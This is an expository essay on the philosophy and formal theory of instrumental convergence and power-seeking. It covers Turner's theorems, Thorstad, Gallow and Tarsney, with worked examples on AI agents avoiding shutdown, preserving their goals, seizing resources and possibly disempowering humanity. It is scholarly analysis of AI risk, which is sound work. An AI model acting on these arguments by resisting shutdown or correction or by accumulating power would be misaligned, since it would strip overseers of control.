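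Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do, and reasoning from convergent instrumental reasons is one of them. The others are to trust that its designers gave it the goal they intended, or, if they copied it from a human brain, to expect it to have inherited human motives. Predicting from convergent reasons requires the least knowledge of the agent. It also becomes more useful as the agent becomes more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. Bostrom expects such an agent to pursue the convergent values, but he doesn't claim that anyone could foresee the specific actions it would take.

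### Four orderings out of six

"A wide range of final goals" is vague, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced it with a count. The simplest case has three end states, A, B and C, which an agent can never leave once it enters them. If the agent goes left, it ends up in A. If it goes right, it comes to a junction where it can choose between B and C. Only the end states pay any reward, and all three are equally far away. Suppose the agent's rewards for them are 3, 2 and 1, but the observer doesn't know in which order:

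| Reward in A | Reward in B | Reward in C | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Going right is optimal for four of the six orderings, because the agent can pick the better of B and C when it gets there. It goes left only if A is the best of all three.

The result doesn't depend on the numbers 3, 2 and 1. Take any reward function that makes going left strictly better, and swap the rewards of A and B. The highest reward is now in B, so going right is strictly better. Swapping A and C instead puts the highest reward in C, which also favours going right. Each reward function that favours left can therefore be matched with two that favour right, and no two of those that favour left share a match. At least two-thirds of the orderings must then make going right at least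 as good as going left. If the junction leads to n end states instead of two, there are n such swaps, and the fraction is at least

n/(n + 1)

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that this is also a lower bound on a probability if every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution.

Turner and colleagues call all the rearrangements of a reward function its *orbit*. They say that "most" reward functions favour going right if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour right as strictly favour left. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", since it allows a tie. But if going right offers everything that going left does plus something useful, they also show that the reverse claim, that most reward functions favour going left, is false. The definition counts every rearrangement equally,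 though they acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice.

### Applying the count to shutdown

Researchers often represent shutdown as an end state, because an agent that is off can't do anything else. Suppose an agent could either shut down or settle in any of 999 other states. Shutdown is the best end state in only one of every 1,000 orderings. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man, in which a player caught by a ghost enters a permanent "game over" state. By staying alive, the player can reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour not dying immediately, even though most of them don't resemble the game's usual score.

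Each of the other end states is also the best in one ordering out of 1,000, so the observer can be just as confident that the agent won't settle in any other particular state, and she has no idea where it will settle. Shutdown is different because the agent can't pass through it on the way to somewhere else. A robot can cross the middle of a room without wanting to stay there permanently, but it has to avoid shutdown completely if it doesn't want to be switched off permanently.

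This kind of forecast applies when the observer doesn't know the agent's goal. If she learns that the agent values shutdown most, she should predict that it will shut down, however many other orderings there are.

### Power as average achievable value

Turner and colleagues start from the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure the power of a state s by the best value the agent can achieve from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

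Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over reward functions, V*(s) is the best total discounted reward starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step, so the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

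Suppose the reward of each state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An end state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The junction has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. A junction with n end states has a power of n/(n + 1).

An agent *seeks power*, on this definition, when it moves to a state with more power than the alternatives. This needn't involve other people. A hiker who walks to a crossroads instead of a dead end is seeking power.

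It also isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek power. Suppose one path leads to a hub from which an agent can reach three end states, while a shortcut leads to a junction that reaches only two of them. The hub has a power of 3/4 and the junction 2/3. An agent that cares almost as much about later rewards as about earlier ones will take the shortcut unless the best end state is the one the junction can't reach, so it takes the path to the hub for only a third of its possible goals. Turner and colleagues use a small environment with the same power values and probabilities to prove that the action that seeks more power can be less likely to be optimal.

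### What the theorem assumes

The swapping argument depends on a symmetry in the environment. The options on the right must contain a copy of those on the left, meaning that swapping some pairs of states would turn everything the agent can do on the left into something it can do on the right. A small amount of randomness can break this symmetry. Suppose the rewards in A, B and C are 3, 2.9 and 0 in some order, and an agent that chooses B or C ends up in the other one 10% of the time, while going left always leads to A. The agent goes left if the reward in A is 3. It also goes left if the reward in A is 2.9, because it can expect at most 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from going right. Going left is therefore optimal for four of the six orderings, although it leads to only one end state. Turner and colleagues say that irregular randomness of this kind can make the symmetry hard to find, and they leave environments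 that are almost symmetric to future work.

Distance matters too. Suppose A is one step closer than B and C, the rewards are again 3, 2 and 1, and γ = 0.5. A reward of 3 that starts a step later is worth only as much as a reward of 1.5 in A, so the agent prefers a reward of 2 in A. Going right is then optimal for only two of the six orderings. This is a problem for forecasts about shutdown, because an agent can often reach shutdown sooner than anything else.

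Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by considering an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future, so a delay doesn't lower that average. Turner's thesis extends the result to discount factors close enough to 1, for almost all reward functions. How close depends on the rewards. An agent choosing between a reward of 2 in A and a reward of 3 one step later will wait if γ is above 2/3, but if the reward in A is 2.99, it will wait only if γ is above about 0.997.

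The theorems also assume a finite number of states, an agent that can observe which state it is in, and rewards that depend only on the state. They cover keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they caution that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

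### Agents that are only near-optimal

These results concern perfectly optimal agents. In an appendix to his thesis, Turner considers agents that may lose up to ε of reward per step, whichever state they are in. If one action strictly seeks more power than another and is strictly more likely to be optimal, he proves that both comparisons still hold for some ε above zero. But he notes that this ε may be extremely small, and says the results "do not seem very practically interesting" for that reason.

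Turner counts a goal in favour of an action if at least one near-optimal policy takes that action. For a shared feature, an observer needs every near-optimal policy to take it. The difference shows up in the case with three end states and rewards of 3, 2 and 1, for an agent that maximises average reward:

| Tolerance per step | Orderings for which going right is near-optimal | Orderings for which going left is near-optimal | Orderings for which only going right is near-optimal |
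|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| At least 1 but less than 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 or more | 6 | 6 | 0 |

At a tolerance of 1, going right is near-optimal for more goals than before. But the observer's forecast is weaker, because a near-optimal agent can go left for four of the six goals.

At a tolerance of 2, the tendency disappears, and Turner proves that this always happens once the tolerance equals the whole range of rewards. If every reward lies between b and c, every policy's average reward per step does too, so even the worst policy falls short of the best by at most c − b. With a tolerance that large, every policy is near-optimal for every goal, so an observer learns nothing about an agent's behavior from knowing that it is near-optimal.

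Adding more options can't make up for a large tolerance. Suppose again that each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the tolerance is 0.5. No reward is above 1, so the agent can accept shutdown whenever the reward for shutdown is at least 0.5. This is true for half of its possible goals, even if there are a million other end states. In general, if the tolerance is ε, the share of goals for which the agent must avoid shutdown is at most 1 − ε.

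For the other goals, the agent's behavior depends on how it chooses among near-optimal policies. Turner points out that a tie-breaking rule could make the agent seek power less often than the theorem suggests. He regards another chapter of the thesis, on decision-making procedures that needn't be optimal, as the more practical extension.

### When an agent leaves a region alone

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model resources directly. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes their universe as a finite number of regions, each of which changes according to its current state and what the agent does there. At each step the agent has a stock of resources, which it can spend in any region or save. Spending some may bring in more. The agent tries to maximise the total utility of all the regions over a fixed number of steps. The main result is that the agent loses nothing by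 draining a region it is indifferent to, and strictly prefers to drain it if using the resources elsewhere would yield more utility.

Suppose an agent cares about a factory, where each unit of metal is worth 1 point, and a nearby village has 10 units. The agent can take the metal by force or try to buy it for 4 units' worth of other goods. What it does depends on the cost of force, on whether the village will sell, and on how much the agent cares about the village being undisturbed:

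| Cost of force | Will the village sell? | Value to the agent of an undisturbed village | Gain from force | Gain from trade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 0 | 8 | 6 | Takes the metal |
| 7 | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 | Trades |
| 12 | No | 0 | −2 | None | Leaves the village alone |
| 2 | No | 3 | 5 | None | Takes the metal |
| 2 | No | 9 | −1 | None | Leaves the village alone |

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, predicts that agents will trade and cooperate only as long as they gain more that way than by taking the resources. The first two rows illustrate this prediction. A village that relies on trade is therefore safe only until the agent finds a way to use force that takes fewer resources.

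MIRI also writes that powerful agents won't leave people alone unless they value the regions where people live. In the example, the village is also safe if using force is difficult enough, but that protection may not last as the agent's technology improves. A little concern for the village isn't enough either, since an agent that values an undisturbed village at 3 points will still take metal worth a net 8 points to it.

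This model doesn't involve counting goals, so it avoids the question of what "most" means. But the observer has to know the agent's values well enough to say that it is nearly indifferent to the village, and she can't learn from the model how many AI systems would be that indifferent. Thorstad therefore treats the result as a claim about how an agent trades off its values. He thinks it adds little to familiar debates about such trade-offs and doesn't rest on instrumental convergence.

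### Thorstad's three claims

The argument that AI may disempower humanity needs more than the theorems show, according to Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a paper from June. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, separates three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
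- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** those agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals. But he wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Robbery therefore has a large gap for him, despite the money. Establishing Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires showing that an AI would lack any concern strong enough to stop it, and Thorstad thinks neither the theorems nor the usual informal arguments show this.

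Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues prove a result about avoiding shutdown, while the argument depends on agents trying to disempower people. An agent that avoids shutdown may want very little power over people. Resistance to shutdown matters later in the argument, to explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them. The theorem's definition of power doesn't close this gap, because an agent that wants to save the whales also does better in a state from which it can achieve more. Thorstad adds that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, a point he takes from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow.

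Thorstad also questions whether counting end states can predict what an agent will do. Suppose there are two ordinary end states, and we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a group of eight connected states in which an agent can only count sheep and from which it can never return. Dreamland contains eight of the ten end states, so by the same count the agent settles there for 80% of orderings. If that forecast is right, Thorstad says, Dreamland gives designers an easy way to make agents harmless. If it's wrong because an intelligent agent would see that all the dream states are about equally good, then counting end states isn't a reliable way to predict what the agent would do about shutdown either.

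The second possibility is much more plausible. An agent that wants paperclips gets none in any of the dream states, so dividing shutdown into eight of them gives it no new reason to shut down, just as the observer learned nothing about the driver's preferences by dividing her route into 98 streets. A defender of the theorem can answer that the outcomes outside Dreamland differ in ways that matter to many goals, and this is probably true of some of them. But thousands of final screens in Pac-Man may differ only in details that matter to few realistic goals, and a defender who doesn't count such differences needs to explain which differences should count.

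Thorstad's deepest objection is to rearranging rewards at all. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values describes a person who would enjoy robbing her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would create many more rearrangements that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. He argues that, similarly, most rearrangements of an AI's rewards may favour avoiding shutdown even though its training made such rewards unlikely.

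### How much the designers' success matters

Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They write that their results describe what to expect from an arbitrary reward function when we have no other information, and that we do have some, because designers try to specify good goals. They reply that designers may still find it hard to specify a goal that doesn't reward seeking power in harmful ways.

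We can put numbers on this disagreement. Suppose the designers have some chance of giving an agent a goal for which it accepts shutdown, and if they fail, the rewards of its end states are in a random order. The probability that it avoids shutdown is then:

| Designers' chance of success | 2 other end states | 999 other end states |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.7% | 10% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 10% | 60% | 90% |

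Turner's thesis shows that the share of goals that favour seeking power grows with the amount of power at stake, which moves the observer from the first column of results to the second. This adds to the argument, but it can never raise the probability above the designers' chance of failure, which the theorem doesn't estimate. A random order is also a rough model of what happens when designers fail, since a goal that goes wrong in training will probably still resemble the one they intended.

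Thorstad accepts that designers make mistakes. He cites an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few dry tomato plants as possible and learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. But he thinks more capable systems are less likely to misunderstand what people want. As an example, he asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused, replying that its goal was to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

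This is weak evidence about what such a system would do if it could carry out the plan. Turner had already answered a similar argument in his thesis by pointing out that an AI may know exactly what people want and still act on some other objective. Bostrom likewise argues that an agent can have almost any combination of intelligence and final goal. They argue only that such an agent is possible, and leave open how often training would produce one. Thorstad's salary and bank example has a similar weakness, because it describes a person who already has the values in question.

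### How far an agent would go

Bostrom offers a better reply on the question of degree. A person who wants money usually stops short of robbery because they would lose something else they value. If an agent has no competing values and can acquire resources while giving up almost nothing, it may have no reason to stop. Bostrom imagines an advanced AI launching a single self-copying space probe whose copies gradually colonise a large part of the universe. Even if the AI cared only about its home planet, it could use the extra resources to build computers and defences for that planet.

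He makes the same argument about an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using more resources to check its count indefinitely. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility would keep checking as long as no other action had higher expected utility.

This works only if checking is free and the agent is a perfect maximiser. Suppose having the 32 paperclips is worth 1 point, the agent is 99% sure that it has them, and each check followed by any repairs removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt:

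| Check | Remaining doubt | Points gained by checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.00009 |

If each check lowers the score by 0.0005 points, the agent should stop after two. If checks don't lower the score but the agent has a tolerance of 0.001, it can stop after one. Some near-optimal policies might still fill the galaxy with paperclip inspectors, but an observer couldn't predict this from the goal.

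The forecast is much stronger for an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. If a galaxy's worth of material would make 10¹⁶ times as many paperclips as the Earth's, an agent that stopped at the Earth would lose almost all of the achievable value, so it would not count as near-optimal under any small tolerance. The most important thing to know about an unfamiliar goal may therefore be whether its value levels off or keeps growing as the agent gains resources. Neither the count of end states nor the model of regions can be used to predict which kind of goal training will produce.

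A defender can also point out that an AI can be dangerous without wanting unlimited resources. If it has a mildly wrong goal and avoids shutdown, people may be unable to correct the mistake. Turner and colleagues stress this case, writing that agents that maximise average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. Thorstad's objection is compatible with this concern, since he disputes the claim that such agents would go as far as disempowering humanity. However, an agent can avoid shutdown in many ways, from hiding a copy of itself to making itself too useful to switch off, and the theorem doesn't predict which it would choose.

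## Limits on predicting agents whose goals are unknown

The power-seeking theorems cover agents that collect rewards as they move through a finite set of states. The philosophers Dmitri Gallow and Christian Tarsney have considered a much wider range of decisions and asked what an observer can predict if she has no idea what the agent wants. Both conclude that she can predict something, but less than Omohundro and Bostrom suggested.

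A *decision tree* shows the choices an agent may face, the chance events that may follow, and the possible outcomes. Suppose an agent can stay at home, which leads to outcome A, or take a train. The train has a 10% chance of breaking down, which also leads to A. Otherwise the agent reaches a junction and chooses between outcomes B and C. Each complete plan produces a *lottery*, a list of probabilities for the outcomes. Taking the train and then choosing B gives a 10% chance of A and a 90% chance of B.

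A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, and the agent picks the lottery with the highest average utility. If A is worth 0.5, B is worth 0.8 and C is worth 0, then taking the train to B is worth 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77, so the agent leaves home.

### Drawing a goal at random

An observer who knows nothing about an agent's utilities can treat them as randomly drawn, but she has to specify the probability distribution. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), assumes that every outcome has the same expected utility, that a utility is as likely to be a given amount above this average as below it, and that learning one outcome's utility reveals nothing about the others. Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), makes weaker assumptions. He assumes that swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely utility function, that no range of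 utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent is almost certainly not indifferent between all outcomes.

Gallow's assumptions imply that the agent is just as likely to prefer either of two plans to the other. Reflecting every utility about the average, so that 0.7 becomes 0.3 if the average is 0.5, reverses the agent's preference between any two lotteries, and the reflected goal is exactly as likely as the original. So each goal that makes the agent prefer one plan has an equally likely partner that makes it prefer the other.

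Even if no complete plan is more likely than any other to be best, that does not rule out instrumental convergence, because an observer usually wants to predict only the first move. Two of the agent's three plans begin with taking the train, so if the train never breaks down and the utilities are drawn independently from the same distribution, the agent takes the train for two-thirds of goals, as in Turner and colleagues' count. A commenter on Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, made the same point about plans that begin by improving technology. Most of the best plans may begin that way even though no single plan is more likely than the others to be best.

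### Gallow's three biases

Gallow finds that an agent with a random goal is more likely to make some kinds of choice than others, including choices that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent can have A for certain, B for certain, or a fair draw among four other outcomes. The draw's value is the average of four utilities, which is less likely to be extreme than a single utility, so the draw is less likely to be the best option. If all the utilities come from the same normal distribution, the agent picks A for 36% of goals, B for 36%, and the draw for 28%.

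With three options, this bias can't get much stronger. A draw among a vast number of outcomes is worth almost exactly the average, so the agent picks it whenever both alternatives are below average, which happens a quarter of the time. Gallow proves more generally that an agent facing n options picks any given one with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With eleven options, that minimum is less than one in a thousand, so the bias can matter a lot when there are many safe alternatives.

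His proofs assume that each outcome can result from only one option, because a real agent may care about how it reached an outcome as well as the outcome itself. If the agent cares only about the prize and can have any of the four prizes for certain, a random draw among them is never better than taking the best one.

Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving desires. Suppose an agent must either keep its desires and later choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. By its current desires, changing is better only if "change and get a" has higher utility than both "keep and get a" and "keep and get b". If the three utilities are drawn independently from the same distribution, changing is better for a third of goals, so the agent keeps its desires for the other two-thirds.

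The remaining bias is towards having more choices later. For example, suppose an agent sees a different prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With five prizes, the first is the best for one goal in five, so the agent waits on the first day for the other 80% of goals.

This bias can favour risking death. In Gallow's example, an agent can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. With at most two rounds, the game has five possible endings. If their utilities are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the best plan begins with pulling the trigger for about 64% of goals. Two of the three possible plans begin that way, and the risk of death only partly offsets their greater number.

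### When the biases conflict

Resources and technology usually give an agent more plans to choose from, but they may also make the results harder to foresee. Gallow said in the comments on his draft that these effects oppose each other and that he had no idea which would be stronger in a realistic case.

Suppose going left gives an agent a choice between two certain outcomes, while going right gives it a choice among three plans. All the outcomes are different, and their utilities are drawn independently from the same normal distribution.

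| What each plan on the right leads to | Share of goals for which the agent goes right |
|---|---|
| One certain outcome | 60% |
| A fair draw among 4 outcomes | 44% |
| A fair draw among a vast number of outcomes | 25% |

The observer can't predict the direction by counting the plans unless she also knows how much control the agent will have over their results.

Someone predicting an agent's choices also needs to know whether the agent values similar outcomes similarly. Several commenters objected to Gallow's assumption that utilities are independent. In Russian roulette, for example, the assumption means that how much an agent values being alive after one round is unrelated to how much it values being alive without playing. But an agent that cares only whether it lives or dies values these outcomes equally, so it pulls the trigger only if it would rather be dead, which is true for half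 of its possible goals.

The commenter who wrote about plans that begin by improving technology also proposed a model in which an agent makes a million small changes to the world, and getting a technology early makes every later change ten times as large. They expected most random goals to favour getting the technology. In a smaller version, an agent has two moves to turn a dial that starts at 0. Each move can turn the dial one notch in either direction, or the agent can use its first move to get a tool that lets it turn the dial ten notches with its second. Without the tool it can finish at −2, 0 or 2, and with the tool at −10 or 10. If the utilities of these five positions are independent and come from the same distribution, the agent gets the tool for 40% of goals. If it wants to turn the dial as far as possible in a particular direction, it always gets the tool.

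Real agents probably tend to want as much of something as possible, since an agent that likes a little of something often likes more of it. But a prediction that relies on this tendency assumes some knowledge of agents' goals, which the observer is supposed to lack.

### Why Gallow doubts the prediction of catastrophe

Bostrom outlines an argument for fearing that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence, though he hedges most of his claims. Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires would be random, but still thinks the three biases only weakly support Bostrom's conclusion. One choice may be more likely than another and still be unlikely. For example, if you ask people for a number between one and a billion, more will say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either.

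It's also unclear which way the biases point. A world without people might be more predictable, and it might leave the agent with fewer decisions to make, because other agents keep forcing new ones on it. But the outcome of an attempt to kill everyone would depend on how people fought back, which is hard to foresee. An agent that wants to preserve its desires has some reason to fear people who might change them, but those people may also be useful to it.

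Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. Some people answer that a superintelligence could get money or technology at little cost. Gallow replies that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so nobody can call the costs low without assuming something about the agent's desires. His reply is too strong, because an agent with better methods needs less time and material to get the same result, whatever it wants. But he is right that the agent might still object to the methods.

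Thorstad accepts that an AI may value having options, as people do, but says this doesn't show that the AI would cause a catastrophe in order to keep them.

### Tarsney's four kinds of power

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea of convergence, and he distinguishes three strengths of it. Suppose an agent with a random goal has to choose between two positions, one of which offers more of something, such as power. The thing is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more of it as the other, *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each claim must hold for every distribution of goals that meets his three conditions.

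He then defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, and makes "wide" precise in four ways:

| Kind of power | What the more powerful position offers | What the observer can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other position offers, and more | The agent is more likely to choose it |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other position offers, with room to shift its probabilities in every direction | The agent chooses it with probability 1 |
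| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | The agent is at least as likely to choose it |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | The agent is more likely to choose it |

One list of options can include another, as when an agent chooses between a list containing A and B and a list containing A, B and C. An agent whose favourite is C needs the longer list. Any other agent is indifferent between the lists and can toss a coin. If there are no ties between outcomes and each is equally likely to be the favourite, the agent chooses the longer list with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3.

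To illustrate interiority, suppose the weaker position gives the agent a fair draw among the three outcomes, and the stronger one lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other two at 1/4 each. Every agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes gains from the stronger position. If one outcome is worth 1 and the others 0, the agent's expected utility rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If two outcomes are worth 1 and the third 0, it rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

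Tarsney points out that such an agent would also accept some risk to get the stronger position. If the attempt might leave it with its worst outcome, the agent with a single good outcome will accept up to a 1/3 chance of that, and the agent with two good outcomes up to a 1/9 chance. How much the agent will risk therefore depends on its goal, even though the observer can be sure here that it wants more power.

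Permuted inclusion allows the two positions to lead to different outcomes, which is much more common in practice, but the prediction becomes weaker. In Tarsney's example, going up gives A with probability 1/2, B with 1/3 and C with 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries. The first swaps the probabilities of A and B, and the second gives B with probability 2/3 and A and C with 1/6 each. The agent goes up if it prefers A to B and down if it prefers B to A. The second lottery doesn't change this, because it appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway. Going down therefore offers more power on this definition, but the agent is equally likely to go in either direction.

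Permuted interiority rules out such cases because it requires the extra room to help in every direction, but it still can't make the choice certain. Suppose one position gives A with probability 80% and B and C with 10% each. Another lets the agent choose B for certain, a coin toss between A and B, or a coin toss between B and C. If we swap the labels A and B in the first position, its lottery lies well inside the range the second one offers, so the second has more power. But an agent that wants only A will choose the first, which gives it an 80% chance of A instead of at most 50%.

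### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney argues that several of Bostrom's examples fit these definitions. A dead agent can no longer act, so only one lottery is available to it. A living agent can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has other options too. Survival therefore gives an agent more power by inclusion, and typically by interiority.

Information is a case of inclusion because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Suppose one of two roads is closed, and the agent doesn't know which. Picking a road gives it a 50% chance of arriving. If it can find out for free which road is closed, it can take the open one and be certain to arrive, or ignore the answer and keep its 50% chance. This is close to Good's theorem, under which free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility.

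All-purpose resources such as money, energy or computing power fit interiority if they help with every goal the agent might have. Tarsney calls this connection more tenuous, because few resources help with every goal.

Gallow found no general bias towards survival or resources, but this is compatible with Tarsney's result because the two consider different choices. Tarsney compares having a thing with lacking it when nothing else is lost, whereas Gallow allows any decision, including ones where the agent must give something up. Gallow thinks the case where nothing is lost is uninteresting, because birthday candles are useful in the same sense and nobody fears robots that have them. Tarsney answers that an idealised result can still be a good approximation, as Good's theorem is, even though getting information always means giving something up. He agrees that real choices rarely, if ever, satisfy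 inclusion or interiority, because nearly every action rules something out.

An agent with several goals may face a trade-off even over its own survival. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that what serves one goal needn't serve an agent's goals taken together. A robot that wants both to fetch coffee and to obey its owner has a reason to resist being switched off and a reason to allow it. To predict what the robot will do, an observer needs to know its goals and how much each matters to it.

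### Why no complete ranking by power works

Perhaps a better definition of power could rank every pair of positions. Tarsney proves that none can do so and still predict the choice for every distribution that meets his conditions. We can see why with three outcomes and two options:

- **Eliminate:** the agent removes one outcome of its choice and faces a fair draw between the other two.
- **Raise:** the agent gives one outcome of its choice a probability of 3/5, and each of the others gets 1/5.

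An easy-to-please agent likes every outcome but one. It gets 1 by eliminating the bad outcome and 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5 by raising a good one, so it eliminates the bad one. A hard-to-please agent likes only one outcome. It gets 1/2 by eliminating one of the others and 3/5 by raising its favourite, so it raises its favourite.

For goals in between, let the best outcome be worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one x. Eliminating is worth (1 + x)/2 and raising is worth 3/5 + x/5, so the agent eliminates when

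x > 1/3

If each utility is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the agent eliminates for two-thirds of goals. But an observer could give 99% of the probability to goals very close to those of the easy-to-please agent and spread the rest over all other goals. Under this distribution, which still treats the outcomes alike and excludes no goal, the agent would almost certainly eliminate. If she gave the 99% to hard-to-please goals, it would almost certainly raise. Any ranking that puts one option above the other gives the wrong forecast for one of these distributions.

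Counting rearrangements of the utilities, as Turner and colleagues do, doesn't help either. Both options treat the three outcomes alike, so all six orderings of the same utilities lead to the same choice, and the value of x determines which option that is.

One complete measure Tarsney considers is the average, over all sets of outcomes, of the highest probability the agent could give each set. Eliminating scores 0.6875 on this measure and raising scores 0.65. Someone who used this measure to predict what a hard-to-please agent would choose would get the choice wrong.

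### When near-absolute power is available

The observer can predict more if the agent has a chance of *absolute power*, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent's goal, no position is better than this. Tarsney thinks real agents could at most come close to absolute power, but coming close is almost as attractive because expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries.

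Suppose the example had a third option, which lets the agent give any one outcome a probability of 98% and leaves 1% for each of the others. This option is better than raising for every goal, and better than eliminating whenever x is below about 0.98. If utilities are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the agent takes it for 98% of goals. If the agent has a tolerance of 0.01 and doesn't choose at random, it is still the only near-optimal choice for about 92% of goals, so the forecast doesn't depend on perfect optimisation.

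This is for power that costs nothing. If the agent might fail, the forecast again depends on its goal. Suppose it faces a fair draw among the three outcomes unless it tries to seize complete control, and a failed attempt leaves it with the worst outcome:

| Utilities of the three outcomes | Value of not trying | Lowest chance of success worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
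| 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 67% |

If life without the attempt were already worth 0.95 to the agent, the attempt would need a 95% chance of success to be worthwhile. Tarsney says near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or they would lose a great deal by seeking power. In a world with many strong competitors, like today's, he thinks convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do.

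On these definitions, an agent can also gain power without anyone else losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they will accept any topping one of them suggests, so each has absolute power over the pizza. One agent's power more often depends on another's lack of it when they want different things and won't defer to each other, but Tarsney leaves the exact conditions to later work. An agent might also dislike power-seeking in itself. This possibility rules out any certain forecast, but he suspects that weaker forecasts still hold, because an observer who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it.

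### Do extreme resources promote most goals?

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, attacks an earlier step in Bostrom's argument, the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. We usually say that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but Sharadin asks what baseline we should compare it to. The baseline can't be the chance of success if the agent did nothing. Suppose an applicant will get a job unless he contacts the department. Doing nothing promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

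Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with another action. A convergence argument can therefore show only that an action promotes many different goals compared with a particular alternative. For example, whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by eating people than by eating poison, unless he wants to die. This gives us no reason to fear Brett unless he will have to choose between the two.

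Acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal in comparison with acquiring none. An AI will rarely have only these two options, and Sharadin notes that we could prevent such a choice by guaranteeing every agent a moderate income. He thinks the dangerous claim, that extreme resources promote almost any goal better than moderate ones do, is false. For example, if he wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now, a million dollars is no more useful to him than one dollar. He reaches the same conclusion with a rival account of promotion, based on the fit between a goal and the world.

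A gap already makes the comparison Sharadin asks for, since it measures an action against the agent's best alternative. But he may be too quick to say that the two amounts of money are equally useful. A million dollars would help if the price of the gum had gone up or the shop had just closed, so having it could slightly raise the chance of success, which is enough to count as promotion on the probability account. His example still works because getting a million dollars takes time, and he wants the gum now. It works less well for a goal with no deadline, such as making as many paperclips as possible, for which more material is always better. Sharadin answers that nobody has shown that most of a superintelligence's goals would be like this, and that drawing goals at random doesn't give that result. That seems right, but it also means that his argument can't show that such goals are rare.

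### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The paper distinguishes choosing suitable means to one's ends from choosing one's ends for good reasons, and points out that instrumental convergence concerns only means. An agent is irrational about means if it has a goal and doesn't take the means that the goal requires. An agent that abandons a goal isn't irrational in this sense, because it no longer has that goal.

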